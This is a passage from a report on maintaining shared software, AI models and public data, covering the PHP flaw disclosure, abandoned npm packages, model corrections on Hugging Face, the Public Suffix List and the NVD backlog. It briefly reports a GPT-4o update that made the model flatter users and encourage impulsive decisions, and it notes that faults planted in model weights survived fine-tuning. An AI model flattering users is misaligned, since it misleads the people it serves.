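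The disruption would have fallen mostly on people outside the team. Website owners would have had to rewrite old programs, and extension authors would have had to update their add-ons. The team could not easily consult them without revealing the flaw. It could have tested each draft against popular extensions to see how many stopped working, but this required people who understood the core of PHP, and they were busy with other duties. The shortage of people probably made the decision harder, because the team had to argue about risks that it might otherwise have measured.

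The fear of a bad fix was reasonable. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven more critical flaws on 19 November, and that one of the patches completed an October fix that had not fully worked. But the project took only about a month to correct the incomplete fix, much less time than it had spent failing to choose a fix.

### The damage

The project had planned to release the fix on 22 October, after privately giving it to the companies that distribute PHP. On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its demonstration. According to the Foundation, the distributor Chainguard published software containing the fix early the next morning, before the agreed time, so attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's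 questions about this. The Foundation moved the release forward by a day. It did not release the fix immediately because distributors were still preparing their packages, and many users would have had no easy way to install it.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that banks in Japan went offline too. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks by the next day, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said none had succeeded.

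*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks by 29 October. A second firm, Dream, described a campaign that broke into 24 firewalls. On 22 of them, the attackers only left themselves a way back in. They went further on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream could not establish how much the attackers had taken.

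It is less clear whether anyone exploited the flaws before the release. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak. Amazon also reported some exploitation before the public announcement. But Elizabeth Barron, the Foundation's executive director, told Reuters that the Foundation had no evidence of any such exploitation (*PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says*, 2026). If Amazon is right, some attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

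The mass break-ins that many experts expected did not happen. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, attributes this to the flaws being hard to exploit and staying largely secret while the biggest web hosts prepared. A project cannot count on its next flaws being hard to exploit.

Many systems remained exposed after the release. The security service VirusTotal found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses, according to Greig. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, showed versions that the project no longer fixes, and only 85,000 showed the latest version available before the emergency release. These counts cover visible systems, not all of which were necessarily vulnerable. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

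Firewalls show why adoption is slow. A company that updates PHP on its web server within the hour may not know that its firewall also contains PHP, and it usually has to wait for the manufacturer to supply the new version. OpenSSF therefore divides the work among maintainers who write fixes, vendors who put them into products and operators who install them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts some of these duties on manufacturers.

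### What the project changed

The security team has begun to decide by majority and to encourage compromise. According to Greig, the Foundation also says that a serious flaw would now reach its leadership much sooner if difficult trade-offs were holding up the fix. These changes directly address the failure of 2024, because a majority can choose a fix that some members dislike, and someone outside the argument can ask why nothing has shipped. But neither change has yet been tested on another flaw whose danger is unproven, which is the easiest kind to postpone.

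The Foundation had begun adding people before Calif's report. In May it created an Ecosystem Security Team to help sort reports, coordinate repairs and make PHP harder to attack. One developer joined in July to handle security reports and fix the flaws they described. Another joined in September in a short-term role funded by a grant, as Barron (2026) announced in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*.

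The organisation remains small, with an unpaid board. When Reuters interviewed Barron in October, she was its only full-time employee, and it had 14 mostly part-time contractors. OpenSSF argues that funders should pay for expertise, testing, decisions and maintenance as well as audits. The PHP case supports this, since the 2024 audit led a developer to the fault but did not provide the means to decide which repair to use. Companies could pool money for such work, but a grant lasting a few months does not help with a fault that takes two years to resolve.

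### When maintainers stop altogether

PHP at least had a security team. Many smaller projects depend on one or two volunteers, who may change jobs or lose interest. *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, by Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, measures how often this happens and what users do about it. The npm registry is a public collection of packages, which are ready-made pieces of code for JavaScript programs. It held more than a million packages in 2020.

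The researchers selected the 36,164 packages that were downloaded at least 10,000 times in at least one month between 2015 and 2020. They then removed packages that had never been very active and packages that shared a code repository with others, because they could not tell which package the activity in a shared repository belonged to. This left 28,100 packages.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone still maintains a package, because a small one may be finished and need no changes. The researchers counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers had said so, for example by marking the repository as archived, or if at least two years of regular activity had been followed by two years with none. Even a few changes a year kept a package from being counted as inactive.

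By this strict definition, 15% of the packages were abandoned within the six years. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses packages that faded slowly. It also needed two years of records on either side of a silent abandonment, so it could detect one only in the middle two years. If a project uses ten such packages, each with an independent 15% chance of abandonment within six years, the chance that at least one is abandoned in that time is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%.

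The researchers then looked for active public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that directly used a package when its maintainers abandoned it. Only 18% of these projects removed the package during the study, which is roughly comparable with how projects handle ordinary updates. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that it takes almost 14 months for half of projects to install a security patch for a component they use. They also cite a survey in which 69% of developers who had not replaced a vulnerable component said they had not known about the vulnerability.

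At any given moment, a project that still used an abandoned package was on average 1.58 times as likely to remove it if the maintainers had announced that they were abandoning it. If 18% of projects would have removed a silently abandoned package by a certain date, the same ratio implies that about 27% would have removed it after an announcement (1 − 0.82^1.58), and nearly three-quarters would still be using it. Part of the difference may have another cause, because the maintainers chose whether to make an announcement. Those who post a notice may be more likely to recommend a replacement, for example. But a notice takes a few minutes to write, so even a modest effect would justify it.

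Keeping an abandoned package is sometimes reasonable. For *Designing Abandabot*, Miller, He and colleagues interviewed 22 maintainers of JavaScript projects about which abandonments would matter to them. The maintainers considered how important the package's function was, how deeply they had built it into their own code, whether a good alternative existed, and whether outside changes, such as a new version of the surrounding software, would eventually force them to act. A project can keep an abandoned package that adds colour to on-screen text for years, but it has more reason to replace one that handles its users' passwords.

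The answers affect how a warning system should work. Developers already receive so many automatic alerts that they start to ignore them, and a tool that announced every abandonment would make this worse. The researchers therefore built a classifier that uses a language model to predict, from how a project uses a package, whether the project's maintainers would care about losing it. In a test with 124 other maintainers, the classifier predicted their judgments well, and they found its explanations useful. The tool only helps maintainers notice that a package has been abandoned, and somebody still has to replace it.

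### Handing over the work

An exhausted maintainer can hand a project to someone else, but strangers who offer to help are hard to judge. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for about two years, while other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers, to new versions. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted those versions. Collin's fatigue was itself a security weakness because it gave an attacker a reason to seem helpful.

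The next case involved no attacker. The library libxml2 reads files in XML, a common format for structured data, and many programs include it. Its only active maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer, was an unpaid volunteer who spent several hours a week on security reports from other people. In June 2025 he announced that he would treat security flaws like any other bugs, making them public at once and fixing them when he had time. In December 2025 the library came close to having no maintainer. Large companies had used it for years, and a rule about succession would have required little of them. Wellnhofer was worn down mainly by handling reports, which AI has since made much easier to produce.

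### Cheap reports and scarce reviewers

By May 2026, many PHP projects were seeing a sharp rise in reports of security flaws, according to The PHP Foundation (2026). Some of the findings were credible, but many reports were careless AI output that wasted maintainers' time. By June, projects had told the engineer leading the new security team that the reports they received had become much better over the previous couple of months (The PHP Foundation, *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering*, 2026).

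Better reports may not reduce maintainers' work, because a correct report needs a repair, tests and a release, while maintainers can simply close a nonsensical one. Daubois reports that PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and 14 October 2026 and closed 106 other reports that were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe a vulnerability. Daubois adds that an AI-generated report of a crash that cannot be reproduced takes as long to rule out as a real bug takes to confirm.

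These figures leave out the team's backlog, which can grow quickly once reports arrive faster than the team can check them. A team that can check ten reports a week keeps up when it receives nine. If the number arriving doubles to eighteen, eight go unchecked each week, and after a year more than 400 are waiting. If the team checked them in order, it would take about ten months to reach a report of a dangerous flaw that arrived at the end of that year.

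In the volunteer's dilemma, making it easier to report a fault always helps, but the model doesn't include the person who receives the report. With AI, finding and describing a possible flaw takes very little effort, but the work of checking it still falls on a few people who never agreed to do more of it. Proposed repairs written with AI need review too. PHP receives nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year ago, Barron told Reuters, but the number of contributors has not doubled.

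The strain also affects GitHub, which reviews security notices for many open-source projects and gives the flaws their official catalogue numbers. Its queue has grown so long that some reviews take weeks, according to Daubois. PHP avoids this delay because it has had the authority to assign its own numbers since 2019.

AI also helps people check reports. The PHP team uses a restricted OpenAI system to test whether a reported attack works and to find reports that share a cause. In the example of the growing backlog, if half of the eighteen weekly reports were duplicates, grouping them would let the team keep up again. The team also tries to reduce future reports. Barron notes that many submissions describe weaknesses that do not count as vulnerabilities, and that repairing these stops other people from reporting them again. But a person still decides how serious each flaw is and writes or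 reviews every patch, so generating more possible fixes does not help a team that cannot choose among the ones it has.

In August 2026, AI-assisted research showed that a flaw that had looked theoretical for two years could be used against real servers. Two groups reported it on the same day, which suggested that attackers could find it too. Daubois asks people who report flaws to explain above all what an attacker could gain, because this determines how serious a flaw is and is what reports most often leave out. In 2024, PHP's developers had been unable to say what an attacker could gain from this flaw.

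## Who updates the copies of a shared AI model or dataset?

Correcting the original version of a widely copied AI model doesn't fix the older copies that many people use, or the new models trained from those copies. This makes repairing the model harder than repairing PHP, where a website owner only had to install the fix once the maintainers had agreed on it.

Much of the copying goes through Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for download. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports a count of 2,942,466 public models there. Only 97,940 of them, about 3%, had more than 100 downloads.

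### How a correction gets stuck

Suppose a university publishes a model that extracts drug doses from doctors' letters. In May a user finds that it drops decimal commas, so 2,5 mg becomes 25 mg. The university retrains the model and replaces the file on Hugging Face the same week.

Whether users get the corrected model depends on how they got the original. A clinic's program fetches the model by name, so it gets the new file the next time it checks for one. A software firm saved a snapshot, a copy taken at one moment, on its own servers in January, and that copy still has the fault. A second firm fine-tuned the January version, training it further on the firm's own letters about cancer patients. A volunteer then compressed the cancer model to run on a laptop.

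A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that the developer adjusts during training. If W is the January weights and D is the changes the second firm made by fine-tuning, the cancer model's weights are W + D. The university's correction turns the original into W + C, but the cancer model is still W + D. The firm could add both changes to get W + C + D, which sometimes works, but the two changes can interfere with each other. Redoing the fine-tuning on the corrected model is safer, but it requires the old training data, computing time and a new round of tests. The volunteer must then compress the result again.

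The laptop version is not safe to use until the firm, the volunteer and the laptop's owner have all acted on the correction. If each has an even chance of hearing about it and doing so, the chance that it reaches the laptop is one in eight.

Fine-tuning can also remove a fault by accident, so the cancer model may no longer have it, but it would be unwise to count on that. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which faults that researchers had deliberately planted in a model's weights survived later fine-tuning.

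The university can't warn these users because it doesn't know who they are. Hugging Face gives it a download count but no names. A publisher can make users log in and accept terms before downloading, which gives it a list of the first recipients, though not of anyone who got the model from them. Requiring this also puts some people off. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who switched to another model to avoid a licence agreement and a login.

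### When the supplier runs the only copy

OpenAI runs the models behind ChatGPT on its own servers, and in April 2025 it changed the main one, GPT-4o, for everyone twice within days. An update on 25 April made the model flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. Some testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's measurements looked good and it released the update. Users complained, and on 28 April the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

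The same control lets a supplier withdraw a model that people still want to use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had grown attached to the old model, and others had built their work around it. After protests, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, then removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

Users of a hosted model therefore get the supplier's mistakes as quickly as its repairs. The firm with the January snapshot avoids the mistakes and the sudden retirement, but has to find out about corrections for itself. As a compromise, some suppliers offer programmers a dated version that stays the same until an announced retirement date.

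### What happens to models after release

*Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Franch and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 380,000 models as they stood in November 2023. The median model had three commits, which are recorded sets of changes, and 71% had fewer than five. The median time between commits was 27 minutes, so much of this activity was probably part of the original upload. The researchers sorted the models into two groups by activity, and only 16% fell into the more active one. Even in that group, the longest gap without a change averaged 171 days. Commit counts also overstated how actively some models were maintained, because their developers' software had uploaded a new file at every step of training.

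Only 2.5% of the commits counted as corrections, but this is a poor measure of how many faults publishers repaired. The researchers used a language model to classify each commit by its message. It counted routine messages for new weights, such as "update pytorch_model.bin", as improvements, and typo fixes as corrections. If the university had replaced its faulty file without saying why, that repair would probably have counted as an improvement too.

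Studies disagree about whether publishers mostly change the weights or the documentation. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) covers 52,227 language models and reports that weight files account for 41% of file changes and documentation for 11%. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) reports about 225,000 edits to the main documentation file and 138,000 to the most common weight file. Part of the difference is that weights come in many file formats, and the second comparison includes only one of them. Both studies also include changes that developers made during training, so neither shows how many models had their weights repaired after release.

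More recent work suggests that publishers can fail to keep even their own copies synchronized. Many keep their training code on GitHub and the finished model on Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared activity on the two sites for 325 families of language models. In the most common pattern, found in 39% of families, activity on the two sites overlapped little, and often one site became inactive while work continued on the other. Changes on GitHub took an average of 16 days to appear on Hugging Face. The researchers regard this as a lower bound on the real delay because they compared only the timing of the changes, not their content.

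One example is an Indonesian language model. During July and August 2020, its developers corrected model names on GitHub, changed the base model in the code and added a training script. Nobody updated the Hugging Face copy between 23 June and 22 September, when the developers carried over only a few of these changes.

Developers who build software on these models don't change them often either. Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared 2,814 pairs of successive releases from 310 open-source projects. Developers had changed a model in 14% of the pairs and an ordinary software library in 38%. Of the 1,426 changes to models, 89% were additions, and only 44 replaced one model with another. Of the changes that developers gave a reason for, only 12% were a response to something upstream, such as a new version or a retired model.

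Part of the gap between models and libraries comes from the counting method. The researchers identified models by name, so they would have missed any switch to new weights under the same name. Version updates made up 39% of library changes, but the count for models has no such category. Still, a project that keeps adding models and rarely removes any has more to check each year.

### Tracing a model's ancestors

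If the university announced the fault publicly, the laptop's owner would still need to know that the compressed cancer model descends from the university's. Publishers often omit this information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 29.6% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face named a base model in their machine-readable description, and 7.1% named a training dataset. Some models have no base model to name, so the share of derived models that name one must be higher than 29.6%.

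Documentation also gets shorter from one generation to the next. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a derived model's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models have cards whose wording suggests a program wrote them. A standard format doesn't solve this by itself. Erfan and colleagues used a tool to produce a machine-readable inventory for each of the 97,940 more popular models. Every inventory had all the required fields, but information about limitations and responsible use was mostly thin or missing.

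*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who build software with them. Only 28% of the publishers and 31% of the users had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Respondents blamed undocumented base models and information scattered across several websites. Nearly two-thirds of publishers said that time pressure often or always kept them from documenting a model fully. Fewer than one in ten users listed dependence on an unmaintained upstream model among their three main worries. About 6% of those invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

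The survey also asked what people do when they suspect a flaw in a parent model. Both groups relied more on testing their own model's behaviour than on tracing which models descend from which. Testing makes sense for someone who has heard about the flaw, since fine-tuning may have removed it. But the laptop's owner has no reason to test for dropped decimal commas without knowing where the model came from.

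Some developers would struggle to list the models in their own software. An ordinary software project names its libraries in a standard file, which other programs can check for outdated or abandoned ones. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) notes that models have no widely adopted equivalent. A model's name may be in the code, in a settings file or in the command that starts the program.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes a map on which each point is a model and each arrow is a change to a model's weights, and methods for inferring links that nobody recorded. The university could follow the arrows from its own model to find the cancer model and contact the firm. It would still miss every copy a company keeps on its own servers, including the one from January.

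### Names that change hands

An abandoned model's address can end up leading to a different model, whereas an abandoned software package usually stays as its maintainer left it. Programs typically fetch a model by its publisher's account name and the model's name. In September 2025, security researchers at Palo Alto Networks reported that after a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, someone else could register the same account name and upload a different model to the old address. Any program that still used the address would then fetch the replacement. The researchers found that the problem also affected the model catalogues of large cloud companies.

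A publisher may leave without knowing that anyone still uses the address, and without its users finding out. Developers can protect themselves by keeping their own copy or by requesting an exact version, identified by a code computed from its contents. If a stranger takes over the address, a program that requests an exact version stops with an error instead of loading the stranger's model. A platform could protect all its users by never reissuing the name of a deleted account.

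### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

Withdrawing a dataset, like correcting a model, does not affect the copies other people already have. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, and Duke University took down DukeMTMC, a set of surveillance videos from its campus. Both had drawn criticism over privacy. *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third collection of faces, and found that researchers had kept using both withdrawn datasets, often through copies or derived datasets with other names.

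Microsoft said at the time that the employee who had run the site had left, an explanation that gave nobody a reason to delete a copy. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Sasha Luccioni, Frances Corry and colleagues, 2022) found other withdrawn datasets still in circulation. It proposed that publishers explain why they withdrew a dataset, give a timetable and tell holders what to do, and that a central register track withdrawn and modified datasets.

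The nonprofit LAION came closer to this with LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to images on the web, with captions, which developers used to train image generators. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset, removed 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations, and published the cleaned version in August 2024. People who held the old version could compare it with the new one and delete the links that LAION had removed.

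The removed links made up about one in 2.6 million of those on the list, so an ordinary user was very unlikely to come across one. An outsider found them by searching for them. Cleaning the list did not change the image generators that developers had already trained on it.

### Errors in shared tests

Unlike corrections to other datasets, corrections to a benchmark (a set of test problems for comparing AI models) make new scores incomparable with old ones. Suppose a benchmark has 500 programming problems, and the automatic check rejects correct answers to 25 of them. A model that solves every problem scores 95%. If the steward repairs the checks, the same model scores 100%, and nobody can compare that score with older models' scores until someone retests those models. A developer who switches to the corrected version before its competitors do can't compare its scores with theirs, so everyone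 has a reason to wait.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems, which OpenAI released in August 2024 after human developers had screened them for mistakes. Companies then used it widely to advertise new models. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value because many of the checks it had audited rejected correct solutions, and some of the problems had been included in models' training data. A steward can repair the checks, but can't remove the effect of the problems on models already trained on them.

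### A list with thousands of missing entries

Some of the best measurements of what happens in outdated copies come from a much simpler dataset, the Public Suffix List. Software uses it to determine which web addresses belong to separate owners. For example, the list includes co.uk, so software treats google.co.uk and yahoo.co.uk as having different owners. According to the list's website, a site could once set a cookie, a small file for recognising visitors, that browsers would send to every site registered under co.uk. Password managers also use the list to decide where to offer a saved password.

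Nearly every web browser depends on the Public Suffix List, which one or two volunteers maintain as best they can, according to M3AAWG's *Present and Future of the Public Suffix List* (2023). They publish a new version several times a month. In *A First Look at the Privacy Harms of the Public Suffix List* (2023), McQuistin, Snyder and colleagues found 273 GitHub projects that contained the list. Of these, 68 had a fixed copy with no means of updating it, and 43 of the 68 used that copy in working code rather than, say, only in tests. The median age of the fixed copies was 825 days. At the list's average rate of publication, a copy of that age would have missed about 165 versions.

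To estimate the effect, the researchers applied old versions of the list to a large sample of web traffic. They counted the hostnames, such as maps.google.com, that each version put in the wrong group. These are some of the fixed copies they found:

| Project | Age of copy in days | Hostnames in the wrong group |
|---|---|---|
| PyDomainExtractor | 31 | 0 |
| python-fido2 | 188 | 1 |
| SapMachine | 376 | 3,966 |
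| Autopsy | 746 | 21,494 |
| Bitwarden server | 1,596 | 36,326 |
| TSpider | 2,070 | 49,581 |

Bitwarden is a password manager, and police use Autopsy to examine computers. One missing entry, absent from 23 of the 43 projects, was myshopify.com, under which thousands of unrelated shops have their addresses. A password manager without that entry might offer one shop's password on another shop's website. McQuistin and colleagues did not look for stolen passwords, and the harm depends on what the software uses the list for. They tried to notify the maintainers of all 43 projects.

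Another 35 projects tried to update their copy automatically and kept the old one as a fallback. These fallback copies had a median age of 915 days. If the update fails, the software can keep using the old list without showing an error. pes10k (2025), who co-wrote the study, suggested in a discussion of web standards that browsers supply the current list to other programs, so that developers would not need to bundle copies.

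### Is it better to keep an old copy?

Pinning means fixing a program to one version of something it uses. This protects the program from unexpected changes and from a stranger who takes over the publisher's name. Researchers also need a fixed benchmark to compare models fairly. A hospital that has tested a model wants to keep running the version it tested.

Pinning still leaves open how long to wait before moving to a newer version. Suppose that testing and installing an update takes k hours of work, that the publisher issues r corrections a month, and that each missing correction costs the user c hours a month. If the user updates every T months, a correction waits T/2 months on average. The total burden in hours a month is then

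k/T + r × c × T/2,

which is smallest when T = √(2k/(r × c)).

With k = 8, r = 1 and c = 1, the best interval is four months and the burden is four hours a month. Updating every month would take 8.5 hours a month. A user who never updated would lack 48 corrections after four years and lose 48 hours a month as a result. The expected loss from updates that break something can be added to k. This justifies waiting longer between updates, but quadrupling k only doubles the best interval.

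The figures for the Public Suffix List are consistent with this. The four fixed copies less than eight months old each put four hostnames or fewer in the wrong group, whereas copies about ten months old misplaced more than 2,000. A project could therefore have pinned the list, updated it twice a year and avoided nearly all the errors the researchers measured. New entries may matter more later, as more websites use them.

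Most publishers on Hugging Face change little after uploading a model, so users who pin a typical model to one version will probably miss almost no corrections. If the model's predictions get worse because the world has changed, its users will have to notice this themselves, and often retrain or replace the model.

The formula treats all corrections alike, but a fault that multiplies doses by ten can't wait four months. The publisher has to warn people about such faults outside the normal schedule. If the university published three sample letters with its warning, the cancer firm could find out in a few minutes whether its own model had inherited the fault. If it had, the firm could stop using the model that day, even if retraining would take until autumn.

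## What happens when the only steward of shared public data falters?

When a government agency maintains shared data, rather than one or two volunteers as with the Public Suffix List, users know who is responsible and where to send complaints. But they also come to depend on that agency's budget, contracts and staff. Between 2024 and 2026 this dependence caused trouble for the users of two American resources, a catalogue of software flaws and a programme of health surveys.

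### Two catalogues of software flaws

Everyone dealing with a software flaw needs a common name for it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has supplied these names, in the form of catalogue numbers, since 1999. The numbers that leaked before PHP's emergency release in October 2026 were CVE numbers. More than 530 organisations, including software vendors and national cybersecurity agencies, can assign numbers and publish records, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). The research organisation MITRE helps run the programme under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the only federal sponsor.

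A new CVE record may contain little more than a number and a description. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a separate service of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), copies each record within about an hour. Its analysts then add details, a step called enrichment.

| Part of the record | Who usually supplies it | What users do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and description | The organisation that assigns the number | Make sure they are all discussing the same flaw |
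| Severity score | The same organisation, CISA or the NVD | Decide how soon to install a fix |
| Machine-readable list of affected products | The NVD | Check automatically whether they run the faulty software |

Suppose a hospital has a scanner with a record of the programs on its computers. The list of products affected by a new flaw includes every version of a certain database program before 4.2. The hospital runs version 4.1, so the scanner raises an alert. If the scanner relies on the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and nobody has written that list, it raises no alert, just as it would if the hospital were safe.

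### How the backlog grew

Until 2024 the analysts generally kept up with new flaws. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the trouble to a contract and a budget. The analysts worked for a contractor that a larger company bought in January 2021. NIST could award the contract only to a small business, so its managers knew by July 2022 that this contractor was ineligible for the renewal. They had until February 2024 to replace it.

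Meanwhile, the database lost about half its funding. CISA had contributed nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year but did not renew its support for 2024. The head of the NIST division that oversaw the database was unwilling to ask for more money, citing other priorities. In February 2024 the contract lapsed and analysis nearly stopped. NIST's leaders transferred extra funds more than a month later. A new contract began in May, but the new team was not fully trained until November.

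At the start of June 2024, about 13,000 flaws were waiting for analysis, and NIST had publicly promised to clear them by the end of September. The inspectors calculated that this would have required analysing about 6,200 flaws a month, including 3,250 from the backlog. They estimated that even a fully trained team doing nothing else could have analysed only 5,300 a month. In 2025 NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaws, 45% more than in any earlier year, but more than 27,000 were still waiting at the end of the year.

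In April 2024, more than 50 security professionals complained in an open letter to Congress and the Secretary of Commerce. The letter's organiser said that neither NIST nor the Commerce Department had replied. When the Office of Inspector General later surveyed the signatories, 75% of those who answered said they relied on the database less than before the backlog, but 80% agreed that it provided unique data. Although people who sign a complaint are not typical users, their answers suggest that even dissatisfied users could not fully replace the database.

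Of the six maintenance tasks, deciding and fixing failed. The analysis was clearly NIST's job, and NIST had the authority to do it, but it lacked enough trained analysts and a plan for the database. After missing its target, it did not announce another. The inspectors observed that no law specifically requires NIST to achieve particular results with the database. NIST's lawyers objected that several laws together oblige it to provide such a service and to score flaws in open-source software. The inspectors replied that those laws generally leave open how NIST should run the database.

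### The backup that dropped the hardest job

In May 2024 CISA began analysing flaws itself, in a programme called Vulnrichment. NIST could have used the results to reduce its backlog, but it did not want to present CISA's work as its own, and its system could not show which agency had supplied a piece of data until NIST finished adapting it in March 2025. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the two agencies duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times, and both used the same contractor. The Office of Inspector General estimated the waste at about $200,000.

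The product lists took CISA's analysts more time than anything else, and CISA stopped writing them in December 2024, leaving NIST once again the only federal source. Severity scores were much easier to get elsewhere. By August 2025 nearly 80% of the organisations that submit CVE records were including scores, and CISA scored flaws that arrived without one. NIST still rescored some flaws, arguing that submitters might be biased.

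A second score may add little. Specialists from the inspectors' office scored 69 flaws twice, with a different person each time, and the two ratings matched in full for only eight flaws. The test was strict, since a difference in any part of the rating counted as a mismatch, and NIST pointed out that its own analysts train for months and double-check their scores. Even so, analysts' time was better spent on flaws with no product list than on flaws that already had a score.

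### The near-lapse of April 2025

In April 2025, MITRE warned that its federal funding for the CVE programme was about to expire. CISA extended the contract within hours, reportedly for 11 months. In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, Hartman wrote on behalf of CISA that "there was no funding issue" and blamed contract administration. But Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) quotes a MITRE statement that refers to "incremental funding" to keep the service going. On either account, a service used worldwide depended on one agency renewing a contract on time.

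None of the six tasks failed, because the service never stopped, but reporting and distribution were at risk. Without common numbers, two vendors might announce fixes for the same flaw under different names, and a customer would have trouble telling whether it had one problem or two.

Others quickly offered substitutes. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* describes a planned nonprofit that would take over MITRE's work, and a decentralised numbering scheme from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs its own vulnerability database, but it relies on CVE numbers.

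CVE numbers are useful mainly because everyone uses the same ones. If half the vendors switched to another scheme, users would have to search both and work out which entries matched. ENISA has instead taken on more of the work inside CVE. It began assigning numbers in 2024, and in November 2025 it became one of the bodies that oversee groups of numbering organisations. It now wants the same rank as CISA and MITRE. This would give the single list more than one capable steward, although CISA remains the only federal sponsor.

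A backup protects users much less if it can fail for the same reason as the original. Suppose each of two stewards has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.04%, or once in 2,500 years. If half of each steward's risk comes from a shared cause, such as one government's budget, the chance is about 1%, or once in a century. Vulnrichment relied on the same government and contractor as the database it duplicated.

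### How the two catalogues stand in late 2026

The CVE programme still had money after the 11 months ended, but its place in law is less secure. Two members of Congress proposed an amendment that would write the programme into law and give it a 15-member board, with rotating seats for industry, researchers and foreign governments. The amendment did not reach a vote in the House in July 2026. Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose office at CISA helped oversee CVE, told a conference in August that legal recognition would help but that detailed rules could make the programme harder to adapt, Government Executive reported. For example, CISA plans to let selected AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws their own models find, and a law that fixed who may sit on CVE's boards might keep out people who understand that work. CISA also stood to lose experience, because Cerkovnik was leaving by October, according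 to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

NIST no longer tries to analyse every flaw. It announced that from 15 April 2026 it would prioritise those that meet certain criteria (NIST, 2026). Endor Labs' *Surge in submissions forces NIST to change how it handles CVEs* (2026) lists three groups: flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a presidential order defines as critical. Other flaws still get an entry but no scheduled analysis. NIST also moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a category named "Not Scheduled", which removed those flaws from the queue without most of the analysis being done.

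Some such retreat was probably unavoidable. Abdullahi (2026) reported in mid-November that the year's total of CVEs had passed 100,000. At its record 2025 pace, NIST would analyse 42,000 of them in a year. The other 58,000 would be more than twice the entire backlog at the end of 2025. Replacing the contractor on time would have prevented the collapse of February 2024, but NIST would still have fallen behind by now.

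The new criteria prioritise the needs of the government that pays for the database. A hospital in Portugal may depend on a laboratory program that no American agency uses. The hospital can email NIST to request an analysis, which NIST will do "as resources allow". Otherwise it must buy the information or work it out for itself. If 1,000 hospitals each spend half an hour checking which versions of the program are affected, they spend 500 hours on work that one analyst could have done for all of them.

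The vendors who report flaws could supply more of the product lists, since they know their own software best. But even large companies struggle to write the lists in NIST's format, and analysts often have to redo them. NIST is developing a tool to let outsiders contribute. CISA published a plan in September to improve CVE records, but Tom Alrich, a specialist quoted in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), objected that nothing in the plan would reduce the growing share of records without a machine-readable product name.

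### Health surveys that stopped partway

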